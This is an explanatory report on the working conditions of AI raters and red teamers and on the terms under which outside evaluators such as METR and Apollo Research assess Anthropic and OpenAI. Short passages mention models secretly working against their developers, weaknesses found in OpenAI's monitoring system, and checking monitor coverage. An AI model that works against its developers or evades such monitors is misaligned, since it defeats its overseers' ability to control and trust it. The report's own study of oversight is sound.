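### What American raters report

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. The Alphabet Workers Union, which organises workers at Google's parent company and its suppliers, conducted the research with its parent union, the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity, an advocacy group.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
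|---|---|
| Worry about meeting their financial responsibilities | 86% |
| Rely on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid | 25% |
| Spend at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks | 66% |
| Spend more than eight hours a week waiting | 26% |
| Receive pay when no tasks are available | 30% |
| Regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training | 87% |
| Have health insurance from their employer | 23% |

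The median wage was $15 an hour and the median working week had 29 paid hours. AWU-CWA and TechEquity multiply these to get annual earnings of $22,620, which assumes 52 weeks of uninterrupted work. If a worker with the median wage and hours also spent three unpaid hours a week waiting for tasks, her effective wage would fall to $13.59 an hour, and with eight unpaid hours it would fall to $11.76.

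Many of these workers get an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those who get one said it was often too short for accurate work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also criticise unpaid training, unclear measures of performance and the lack of mental health protection. But workers valued the job's flexibility and how easy it was to get into.

Unions that want to organise these workers produced the survey, and people with complaints had more reason to answer it. There is no register of data workers from which to draw a random sample, so the percentages describe the 160 respondents, not American data workers as a whole. The survey also covers data work in general, of which testing AI systems is only a part. Still, answers about concrete matters, such as whether waiting time is paid, are less easily biased than answers about how worried workers are.

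### Experts by the hour

Some newer vendors recruit lawyers, doctors, screenwriters and other professionals. The best known is Mercor, whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article by Lora Kelley carried by The Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 per person per day, or about three hours' pay at $45 an hour. That hourly rate was the starting pay in another company's advertisement for copywriters, which led applicants to Mercor.

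Much of the work is a form of evaluation. Contractors write a request that someone might make of a chatbot, then a checklist of what a good answer must contain. Some projects accept only "stumpers", which are requests the model can't yet handle. Writing stumpers resembles red teaming, although the aim is usually to make the model more capable rather than safer.

People can enjoy this work. Katya, a writer who lost her content marketing work to AI, told Dzieza that her first Mercor project was fun and felt like a real job. A playwright he interviewed was making $10,000 a month. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* profiles Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who earns as much from 20 hours a week at Mercor as from 40 hours helping families. The article also mentions a hospital doctor who logs on for about ten hours on her days off.

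Kozak and the doctor have other jobs, so they can get by if a project stops. Katya was counting on the money from her project for a deposit on a flat, but Mercor paused it two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. On a later project she had to write harder requests in the same time for $8 an hour less. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed described the same rising demands, shorter deadlines and falling pay. Mercor ended one project that paid $21 an hour for tagging Instagram videos, then invited the thousands of people on it to do the same job for $16, which was below the minimum wage in California and some other states.

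A communications expert quoted in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* liked watching her earnings rise on the screen, until the client cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled at about the same time, so she also had more people to compete with. The Pulitzer Center reports that workers at Mindrift had to post an elephant emoji to show interest in a project called "Elephant", and those who responded too slowly missed out.

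Mercor's contractors install software that records their working time to the second. It can classify time as unproductive, and Mercor may then deduct that time from their pay. If contractors stop typing for a few minutes, the software prompts them to confirm whether they are working. Vendors defend such software as a way to count hours correctly and to catch people who let a chatbot do the task. Chatbot use is a real problem for vendors, because AI companies that pay for human expertise don't want another model's output.

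Secrecy weakens the workers' position further. Managers refer only to "the client", and a contractor who learns the company's name isn't allowed to tell even her colleagues. Matthew McMullen, who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this secrecy keeps pay down because raters can't prove what work they have done and so can't ask for more money.

Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. She described the contract fairly but didn't explain why contractors should carry nearly all the risk of a client changing its mind. Workers have brought three class actions accusing Mercor of treating them as contractors while controlling them like employees. Surge AI and Scale AI have faced similar suits, and Scale is settling.

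### What an hour really pays

Suppose a tester accepts a project at $45 an hour. In her first week she is paid for 20 hours, but she also spends four hours on onboarding and two waiting for tasks, all unpaid.

Pay per hour worked = (20 × $45) / (20 + 6) = $900 / 26 = $34.62

She has really earned about $35 an hour. To get $45 for every hour, she would need a rate of $58.50. If the onboarding happens only once and the waiting continues at two hours a week, her average depends on how long the project lasts:

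| Length of project | Paid hours | Unpaid hours | Pay per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | 8 | 5 | $27.69 |
| One week | 20 | 6 | $34.62 |
| Ten weeks | 200 | 24 | $40.18 |

The two-day row assumes one hour of waiting. A vendor that cancels early cuts her hourly pay as well as her total pay, because her onboarding time is spread over fewer paid hours.

A rater should count all the time she spends waiting for tasks as work if she has to sit at the computer and grab them before others do. She needn't count it if the vendor tells her that tasks will arrive at two o'clock, since she can go for a walk until then. Before comparing her pay with a salary, she should also subtract the cost of the insurance, taxes and equipment that an employer would pay for.

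### Training a replacement

In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 52% of workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% to replace their own. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes Mercor's recruits as job-seekers who train models to do the work they used to do, and a documentary-maker compared the offer to being handed a shovel to dig his own grave.

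These fears are about two losses. The first is that the rating work runs out. Dzieza met a linguist who had written checklists for a year, submitting three or four a week, until the models began to find the right papers on even the most obscure languages. After that, he was lucky to submit one a week. The project ended, and five months later he still had no work. The second loss is that the profession disappears. His story can't show that, because a model that answers his questions can't necessarily do everything a linguist does.

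A screenwriter who refused the work wouldn't protect the profession either. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, so someone else would take the job. That is a reason not to blame the screenwriter, and it also explains why one person can't bargain for much. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, suggested to Dzieza that workers may need union-like organisations that own their data collectively, so that companies can't play workers off against one another.

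An expert who trains a system gives its owner something that keeps its value after she leaves. It seems reasonable to pay her more than the usual hourly rate, and to give her some money to live on when the project no longer needs her knowledge. The case is strongest when the system is being trained to do the work of a profession. A red teamer who makes a chatbot harder to trick also reduces the need for her own work, but she was hired to prevent those failures.

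### The redundancies at Sama

Employment contracts don't guarantee steady work. In February 2026, Sama workers told two Swedish newspapers what they saw while labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses. The footage included people having sex, using the toilet and handling bank details, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the articles appeared. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi on 16 April. They had six days' notice, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026).

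The parties disagree about why Meta left. In a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, Meta says Sama didn't meet its standards, and Sama rejects this claim. A Kenyan workers' organisation says Meta left because staff spoke out, an allegation Meta had not addressed. Grace gave Arends a similar explanation. She said managers had told staff the articles were the reason and had threatened whoever leaked the information, and that Meta had emptied the work queues around midnight on the day of publication.

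The order of events fits the workers' explanation, but it doesn't prove it. Meta might have left to punish the leak, to escape the bad publicity, or because the articles convinced it that Sama handled private footage badly. A class action and inquiries by British and Kenyan regulators followed, and these may bring out documents that show which it was. (The next section discusses retaliation against the staff of AI companies.)

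Being employees made some difference to the workers. Sama had to follow the redundancy procedure in Kenya's Employment Act, and it offered counselling and help finding other work, whereas a platform contractor may log in one morning and find no tasks. But most of the 1,108 workers were on the Meta contract, so they had no work when Meta left. Grace had been at Sama for more than ten years and earned 30,000 shillings (about $230) a month before tax. She didn't trust the counsellors because she had seen them having lunch with senior managers.

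Most of these workers labelled data rather than tested AI systems, though Sama also sells model evaluation. Raters whose vendor depends on a single client are in the same position.

### How the terms affect the ratings

AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that workers' lack of control leads to worse work and therefore to riskier AI systems. That is plausible, and Dzieza's interviews suggest several ways it could happen.

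A retail expert had to write requests that a model couldn't handle. Her time limit for each one fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, which encouraged her to cheat. She turned off the monitoring software that was there to prevent this and asked chatbots to help her write the requests, and then to make the text sound more human. The client was paying for human ideas about where models fail but received ideas from a model.

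Chris, a television producer, stopped the clock while he read instructions and kept working unpaid when he ran over the time limit. The vendor's records would therefore understate how long the task took. If managers use such records to set the next deadline, it will be too short for anyone who doesn't work for free.

Fear can also keep raters from reporting problems. Chris saw colleagues mention in the chat that a difficult task had taken them too long, and the next day they were gone. A rater who has seen this has good reason not to ask what an unclear guideline means. She will guess, and the client won't find out that the guideline needs rewriting. If she also doesn't know that the product is, for example, a pharmacy chatbot, she can't tell a harmless mistake from a dangerous one.

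None of these accounts includes data on accuracy. Vendors usually have a second team check the work, which may catch many of the errors. Some raters surely work just as carefully under a tight deadline. Better pay might improve ratings by attracting and keeping skilled people, but it could also attract more people who cheat.

An AI company could test fairly cheaply whether raters find more failures when they have more time. It could randomly divide raters into two groups with the same hourly pay and give both the same 60 conversations, with 20 planted failures in total. One group would get 10 minutes per conversation and the other 15. In an invented example, the typical rater finds 12 failures in the shorter time and 17 in the longer. At $45 an hour, the shorter reviews cost $450 per rater, or $37.50 per failure found, and the longer ones cost $675, or $39.71 per failure found. The longer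 reviews cost 50% more in total but only about 6% more per failure found, and the rater misses three failures instead of eight. The company should also count false alarms, and test the effect of pay separately to distinguish it from the effect of time.

### Terms to put in the contract

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes workers who campaigned and went to court after losing their jobs. They objected to their working conditions, not to data work itself, and they wanted recognition for their skills. Better contracts would address much of their complaint.

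Fairwork, a research project coordinated by the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, has published standards for platform work and scores platforms out of ten on fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. The promises in the middle column below are suggestions for testing work and are more specific than Fairwork's principles.

| Term | What the contract could promise | Closest Fairwork principle |
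|---|---|---|
| Paid training | The full hourly rate for onboarding, assessments, new instructions and required waiting | Fair pay |
| Notice | A week's warning before a project ends or its pay falls, or a week's usual earnings instead | Fair contracts |
| A stated purpose | The kind of product, the use of the ratings and the types of content | No direct equivalent |
| A way to dispute scores | Reasons for a low score, and a decision by someone who didn't give it | Fair management |
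| Health cover | Insurance or money to buy it, and counselling where the content is distressing | Fair conditions, in part |

A vendor that pays for training and waiting time has a reason to recruit only as many people as it needs and to tell them when tasks will arrive. It will probably also shorten its onboarding, which is fine as long as raters still learn how to do the work. Fairwork checks pay against the local minimum or living wage after the worker's costs, so a high advertised rate isn't enough if unpaid hours bring actual pay below that level.

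The AI company decides when to pause work, so it can pay a cancellation fee, which the vendor passes on. This addresses the objection vendors will raise, that they can't give notice of a pause they don't know about. For the tester in the example, one week's earnings would be $900, which would help someone in Katya's position and is a small amount for a company that orders data in bulk.

A vendor can tell raters the purpose of their work without naming the client. For example, it can say that they are testing a health chatbot for adults, that the results will help decide whether to release it, and that some conversations are about self-harm. Raters can then refuse the work before signing anything. One of the lawsuits against Mercor concerns a man who learned only after accepting a project that he would have to record sexually explicit scripts. Raters also need to know afterwards what their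 findings changed (see the section on the daily task). To reduce the silence that McMullen describes, the vendor could give each rater a certificate at the end of a project that states the hours, type of work and skill level without naming the client.

Disputes over scores matter most where a low score ends the job. Fairwork expects platforms to give reasons for decisions that affect workers and to let them appeal. The person who hears an appeal about a rating should judge the case before seeing either the worker's answer or the original checker's. If she agrees with the worker, the vendor should correct the score and pay for the time the dispute took. If many raters dispute the same guideline, the guideline is probably at fault. In countries with data protection laws, workers may also be able to request a company's records about them. The African study used records that workers had obtained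 this way.

Health cover depends more on the country. An American contractor may have no insurance at all, while a British one can see a doctor for free but may still lose her income when she is ill. A vendor that hires in many countries could pay a supplement based on local costs. Counselling for people who handle distressing material should continue after the project ends, for the reasons given in the section on health.

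Representation, the last of Fairwork's principles, makes the others easier to enforce, because a company can easily replace a single rater who complains. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want companies to let workers organise and bargain without fear of breaking a non-disclosure agreement. A contract can explicitly allow workers to discuss their pay, hours and treatment with one another and with a union.

A vendor may lose business if it is the only one to offer these terms. In the example, paying for the six extra hours would raise the first week's wages by 30%, and a competitor that didn't pay for them could charge less. The AI company can prevent this by requiring the same terms from every vendor and subcontractor, paying a price that covers them, and asking a sample of workers directly whether they received what was in the contract.

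## Authority, access and freedom to report

Even with fair pay and steady hours, a tester's say in what happens to her findings depends on who can overrule her, what she may look at and whom she may tell. An in-house red teamer often sees a lot but answers to a manager who wants to launch the product. An outside evaluator is harder to overrule but sees only what the company agrees to show.

### Red teams under pressure to lose

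For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. In most cases the interviewees described, the red team started only after engineers had built the software, sometimes just before release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive repairs and a late launch.

Ren and colleagues use the term "organisational resistance" for a company's refusal to make the change that a finding calls for. One tester at an outsourcing firm recalled that by the fifth day of a test, his boss was hinting that the red team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team was testing weather-forecasting software, and it paused the sensors that fed the software and produced fake disaster reports. The managers at first liked the reports as material for social media, but later they were furious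 and ordered the team to stop. The defenders had no means of repairing the flaw, so it remained after the attacks stopped.

Organisational inertia is harder to notice, because the red team reports few problems and everyone is content. One interviewee said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for faults where those colleagues expect them. Another recalled a manager who told the team to use its imagination, since engineers would already have fixed any attack described online. The engineers may have done so, but it is a red team's job to check such assumptions.

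Ren and colleagues use "mediocracy" to describe a company that fixes only the worst faults, usually just enough to keep regulators away. A red teamer at an e-commerce company said her employer wouldn't be the least compliant in AI safety but would aim to be "the second least". At a social media company, four people divided a list of banned keywords among themselves and discussed nothing else, so even faultless reports could miss every harm that wasn't on the list.

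These problems need different remedies. A team that meets resistance needs someone with the power to delay the launch, and a team stuck in inertia needs new people or new targets. Under mediocracy, the red team needs a standard stricter than the regulator's minimum, and only senior management or the regulator can set one.

Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teamers from the design stage, when changes are easier to make. This should reduce resistance, but it could worsen inertia, because red teamers who spend a year with the developers will come to share their assumptions. Ren and colleagues also suggest bringing in people from outside the organisation. An employer could do both, for example by having its own red team comment on the design and a separate group attack the finished product without seeing those comments.

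### Who ends up on the red team

Red teams in the study were often small and junior. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern can find a dangerous fault as well as anyone, but she will have trouble persuading a senior engineer to rebuild his system, and her internship may end before he answers. She may have the knowledge that effective oversight requires, but she lacks the causal power.

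One small red team improved its position by finding a better method. It had too little convincing misinformation to test a model with until one member used ChatGPT to write many versions of each piece. He said that after this the red team, rather than the blue team, led the exercises.

The most distressing work may also go to the people who are least able to refuse it. The red teamer at the e-commerce company said that her team's work on AI-generated pornography had passed from men to women. Men who were uncomfortable with it moved to other tasks or left, and managers thought women were more "stable" and less likely to quit. One man had told her that the images affected his sex life. Her manager worried about the men's health, but she doesn't describe anyone showing the same concern for the women.

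This account of the shift comes mainly from one woman, so it can't show how common the pattern is, but Ren and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies treated AI ethics work as a low-status chore and often gave it to women. An employer can check its own team in an afternoon by counting how much of each category of content each person has handled over the past six months. If one group has handled most of the worst material, asking for volunteers won't be enough, because a junior employee may not feel free to say no. It is safer to rotate the work and give everyone the right to refuse it without penalty, as described in the section on health.

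The study has other limits. It describes how a company can weaken a red team but doesn't measure how common this is. Ren and colleagues recruited through social networks and then asked participants to suggest others, so people who knew one another may have given similar accounts. Only two interviewees were women, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience. Five were university researchers, who don't face opposition from product managers. Some of the work, such as testing a government chatbot against four or five thousand sensitive terms, reflects Chinese rules on content. The study also lacks accounts from the bosses who supposedly wanted the blue team to win.

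One in-house tester called his work very meaningful because he was using an attacker's methods without stealing anything. He planned and ran the attacks, wrote the report and sent suggested repairs to the departments concerned. The other testers also found faults, but several had to stop once they had found them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Safety researchers at large AI companies in the United States can be dismissed even though they are well paid and often well known. In early October 2026 it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three of them, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. CNBC (2026) reported in *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* that Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissal to how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said that all three had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information.

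Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that nobody told him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

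Balesni gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers said in their joint letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

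OpenAI replied that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and is very forgiving of honest mistakes. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

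No public evidence shows who is right. An employer can have good reasons not to describe a leak, since the description might reveal what leaked, but an employer that wanted to get rid of a critic could issue the same statement. Both explanations may be partly true, because someone who spends weeks answering an investigator's questions constantly handles sensitive material, and a company that wants to dismiss him can probably find a rule he has broken.

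The effect on other staff doesn't depend on the answer. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. His account is secondhand but easy to believe. An employee who doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so she will probably avoid more of them than the rules require.

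OpenAI had already made similar dismissals in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). According to Aschenbrenner, whose account is again only one side of the story, OpenAI told him that he would have received only a warning if he hadn't written a memo about security (*OpenAI 8 the right to warn*).

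A company that wants its staff to cooperate with evaluators could prevent much of this. Before an investigation starts, it can give each contact person a written list of what she may share without asking, what needs approval, and who can give that approval within a day. The approver can also settle doubtful cases by email, which leaves a record for both sides. A contact person whose employer won't write such a list should at least keep her own notes of what her manager told her to share.

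### What whistleblower law protects

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models to retaliate against certain employees who report dangers. This protection is part of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include many in-house evaluators and red teamers.

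The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A red teamer who reports that a chatbot insults Muslims is therefore unlikely to qualify.

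The Act also protects only reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Outside evaluators and journalists aren't on this list. If OpenAI did dismiss Balesni and Korbak for talking to METR, this part of the Act probably wouldn't help them, although warnings to their own managers might count. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

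If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court could therefore make a company explain details of a dismissal that a press statement omits.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of the law, whether or not a catastrophe could follow. The EU's Whistleblower Directive also covers self-employed people and contractors' staff, and was due to apply to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. Under the directive, people are generally expected to report internally or to an authority before they go public.

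These rules protect contract raters in the United States least. The California Act refers to employees, and a platform that hires someone as an independent contractor will argue that she isn't an employee. The same wording makes it doubtful that embedded evaluators can rely on the Act against a company that hosts them but doesn't employ them. Anyone about to report something serious should see a lawyer first, because her protection may depend on whether she reports it to the attorney general or to a friend at METR.

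### Anthropic's tiers and METR's terms

Outside evaluators can't be fired by the company they examine, but the company can refuse them further access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company and publish key findings without editorial control. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise.

Anthropic and OpenAI offered less generous terms at first. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Within days, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

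On 15 October Anthropic announced terms with METR and a plan for three tiers of access, which Reuters describes:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, starts here with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which the evaluators may dispute in public.
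- Evaluators in the third tier have access like an employee's and similar publication rights. METR is in this tier.

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

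The right to dispute a redaction publicly lets an evaluator put pressure on the company that made it. Suppose METR writes that a safeguard failed and Anthropic blacks out the number of failures. METR can't print the number, but it can say that readers need it to judge the risk. Anthropic then has to defend the redaction or look as if it is hiding something. This works only if people read the report and METR is willing to annoy a company whose cooperation it needs.

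First-tier evaluators don't have this protection. Anthropic told Reuters that with new firms it reserves the right to approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. That is understandable, since a firm with no record of keeping secrets could do serious damage. But a new evaluator depends on Anthropic's goodwill for promotion to a better tier, so it has the most reason to be polite in its first reports. Anthropic could reduce this problem by announcing in advance what an evaluator must do to move up, such as completing two reviews without a leak.

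### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his blog thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, and only approved employees |
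| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for desired results | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

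METR can choose its own priorities within the training run, and Transluce expects a longer second assessment in early 2027. OpenAI and METR have tentatively agreed to another study, of OpenAI's monitoring system, but have not settled its scope. A METR employee and a Redwood employee had already spent three weeks attacking that system and found new weaknesses, according to METR.

Altman had promised access like an employee's, but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet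 for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI sets such limits. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will examine four areas, from the incentives in training to how the models behave inside OpenAI. OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it would make the company look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

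Apollo can't publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap. If its agreed access doesn't cover the logs, it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers will then know that something is missing, but perhaps not that it concerns a monitor.

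There is a reasonable case for the rule, because engineers can be mistaken and a remark over lunch is weak evidence for a public accusation. Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", also makes it risky for OpenAI to refuse without good cause.

The rule about unapproved employees is harder to defend. If one of them approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer therefore can't report a problem to Apollo in confidence, and she will remember what happened to three colleagues in October. Approved employees are also likely to be the ones OpenAI trusts to be discreet. METR had proposed private staff interviews the day before its agreement with Anthropic became public. An evaluator could treat what it hears in such interviews as a tip and publish only what it can confirm, which would protect the company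 from rumours and the employee from exposure.

The three dismissed researchers also criticised the agreements, which they see as a retreat from Altman's promise. They have an obvious grievance, but they worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and know what an investigator needs to see. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He still thinks the projects are better than nothing and that all four organisations are good choices.

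The two companies' terms on redactions are fairly similar, since METR and Apollo can both tell readers that a redaction matters. The terms differ more in what evaluators can look for. Someone with broad access can find a problem nobody thought to ask about, whereas Apollo's staff have agreed in advance on claims, models and periods. But OpenAI has signed with four organisations at once, while Anthropic describes its other partnerships as at an early stage. These comparisons rest on terms the parties themselves announced, and it's too early to say how either company behaves when an evaluator finds something embarrassing.

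### Trade secrets and independence

AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a competitor. An embedded evaluator may see training methods that were expensive to develop and may work at a rival's office the next month. Companies also worry about attackers. METR reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

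The evidence an evaluator needs is sometimes a company secret. For example, to judge whether training taught a model to deceive its users, an evaluator has to know what the training rewarded, which would also interest the company's rivals. A source told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. A contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" covers everything that isn't already public, the clause gives the company something close to a veto over what the evaluator publishes.

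The companies have discussed two further safeguards. One is to have their own staff observe embedded evaluators at work, which would make candid interviews almost impossible. The other is to bar people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This seems fair for individuals, who can't forget what they have seen, but it would be harmful if applied to whole organisations, because METR works with both companies and few others have its experience.

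Evaluators published a letter in September asking for, at minimum, independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it. In what appears to be the same letter, evaluators also argued that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That condition would seem to rule out Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, because Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025.

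Evaluators may soften a report even when they have full control of its text. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI was supposed to take two days but took six, over three visits, because the investigators noticed gaps in the transcripts and didn't receive a more complete set until the last visit. They then edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their findings and say that nothing important to their conclusions was lost, apart from OpenAI's redactions. But they also say that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced how they wrote, edited and redacted the report.

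They deserve credit for admitting this, and their reasoning isn't cowardly, because a harsher report that ended all such investigations could have made everyone less safe. Still, readers can't tell how much milder the report is as a result. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A contract can't remove the pressure to soften reports while the company is free to choose another evaluator or none.

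Evaluators can tell readers which conclusions they have to take on trust. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, METR marks where its conclusions depend on evidence that the public can't see, and says that it didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

### Who pays for the work

An evaluator that depends on fees from one company has a further reason to soften its criticism. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while also auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. They also describe less obvious ties, such as an assessor who owns shares in an AI company because he used to work there, or who hopes to work there later. OpenAI's protocols do cover conflicts of interest and cool-off periods.

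METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It can afford this because donors support it. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. It still depends on companies for access, and most organisations couldn't raise so much. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests for particular industries, has raised $40 million from investors, who will presumably want it to find paying customers.

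Anthropic itself pays for Faculty's work, but says that in the long run the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments. With a pooled fund, every large developer would pay a fixed contribution, and someone else would assign evaluators to developers. An evaluator could then publish a damning report without losing its income. The difficulty is finding someone to make the assignments who isn't controlled by the developers or the evaluators.

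Some governments have begun to require outside assessment. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A company then can't punish evaluators by going without an audit, but if it picks its own auditor, it can still pick a lenient one, as Enron could. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations, and California has passed laws on such organisations and on a register of AI auditors. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of these organisations, wants the government to license them. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight they could start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their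 customers.

### Can six people audit a company?

After Anthropic announced METR's terms, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and procedures developed over decades. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, leaving some areas unexamined. Other security specialists in the same article welcomed the arrangement, and Krell also prefers it to having none.

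He is right if an audit means checking everything. Three investigators with plenty of AI help struggled for six days with the records of one incident. Anthropic can't easily get more people from METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff and has already placed more than a tenth of them at Anthropic. The evaluators' methods are also immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it's very difficult to learn much from tests beyond the specific settings they use.

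But six people can examine a few important claims well. For example, they could use a random sample of logs to check the company's statement that its monitors catch most dangerous behaviour. They could also choose the claims themselves and keep the choice secret until the work begins, so that the company has to keep every department in order. Because a company might advertise this limited check as an audit of everything, the report should state on its first page what the evaluators examined, what they asked for and didn't get, and what they had no time to look at.

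A narrow question also gives the evaluators a job they can finish, without feeling responsible for the whole company's safety.

### Questions to ask about an evaluator's post

A finding can have an effect either because the company acts on it or because people outside learn about it and put pressure on the company. An in-house evaluator with no right to publish may do valuable work if the release committee listens to her, and an outside evaluator whom the company ignores may still inform a regulator. If the company won't act on findings and people outside can't learn about them, the job is dispensable, however skilled the evaluator is.

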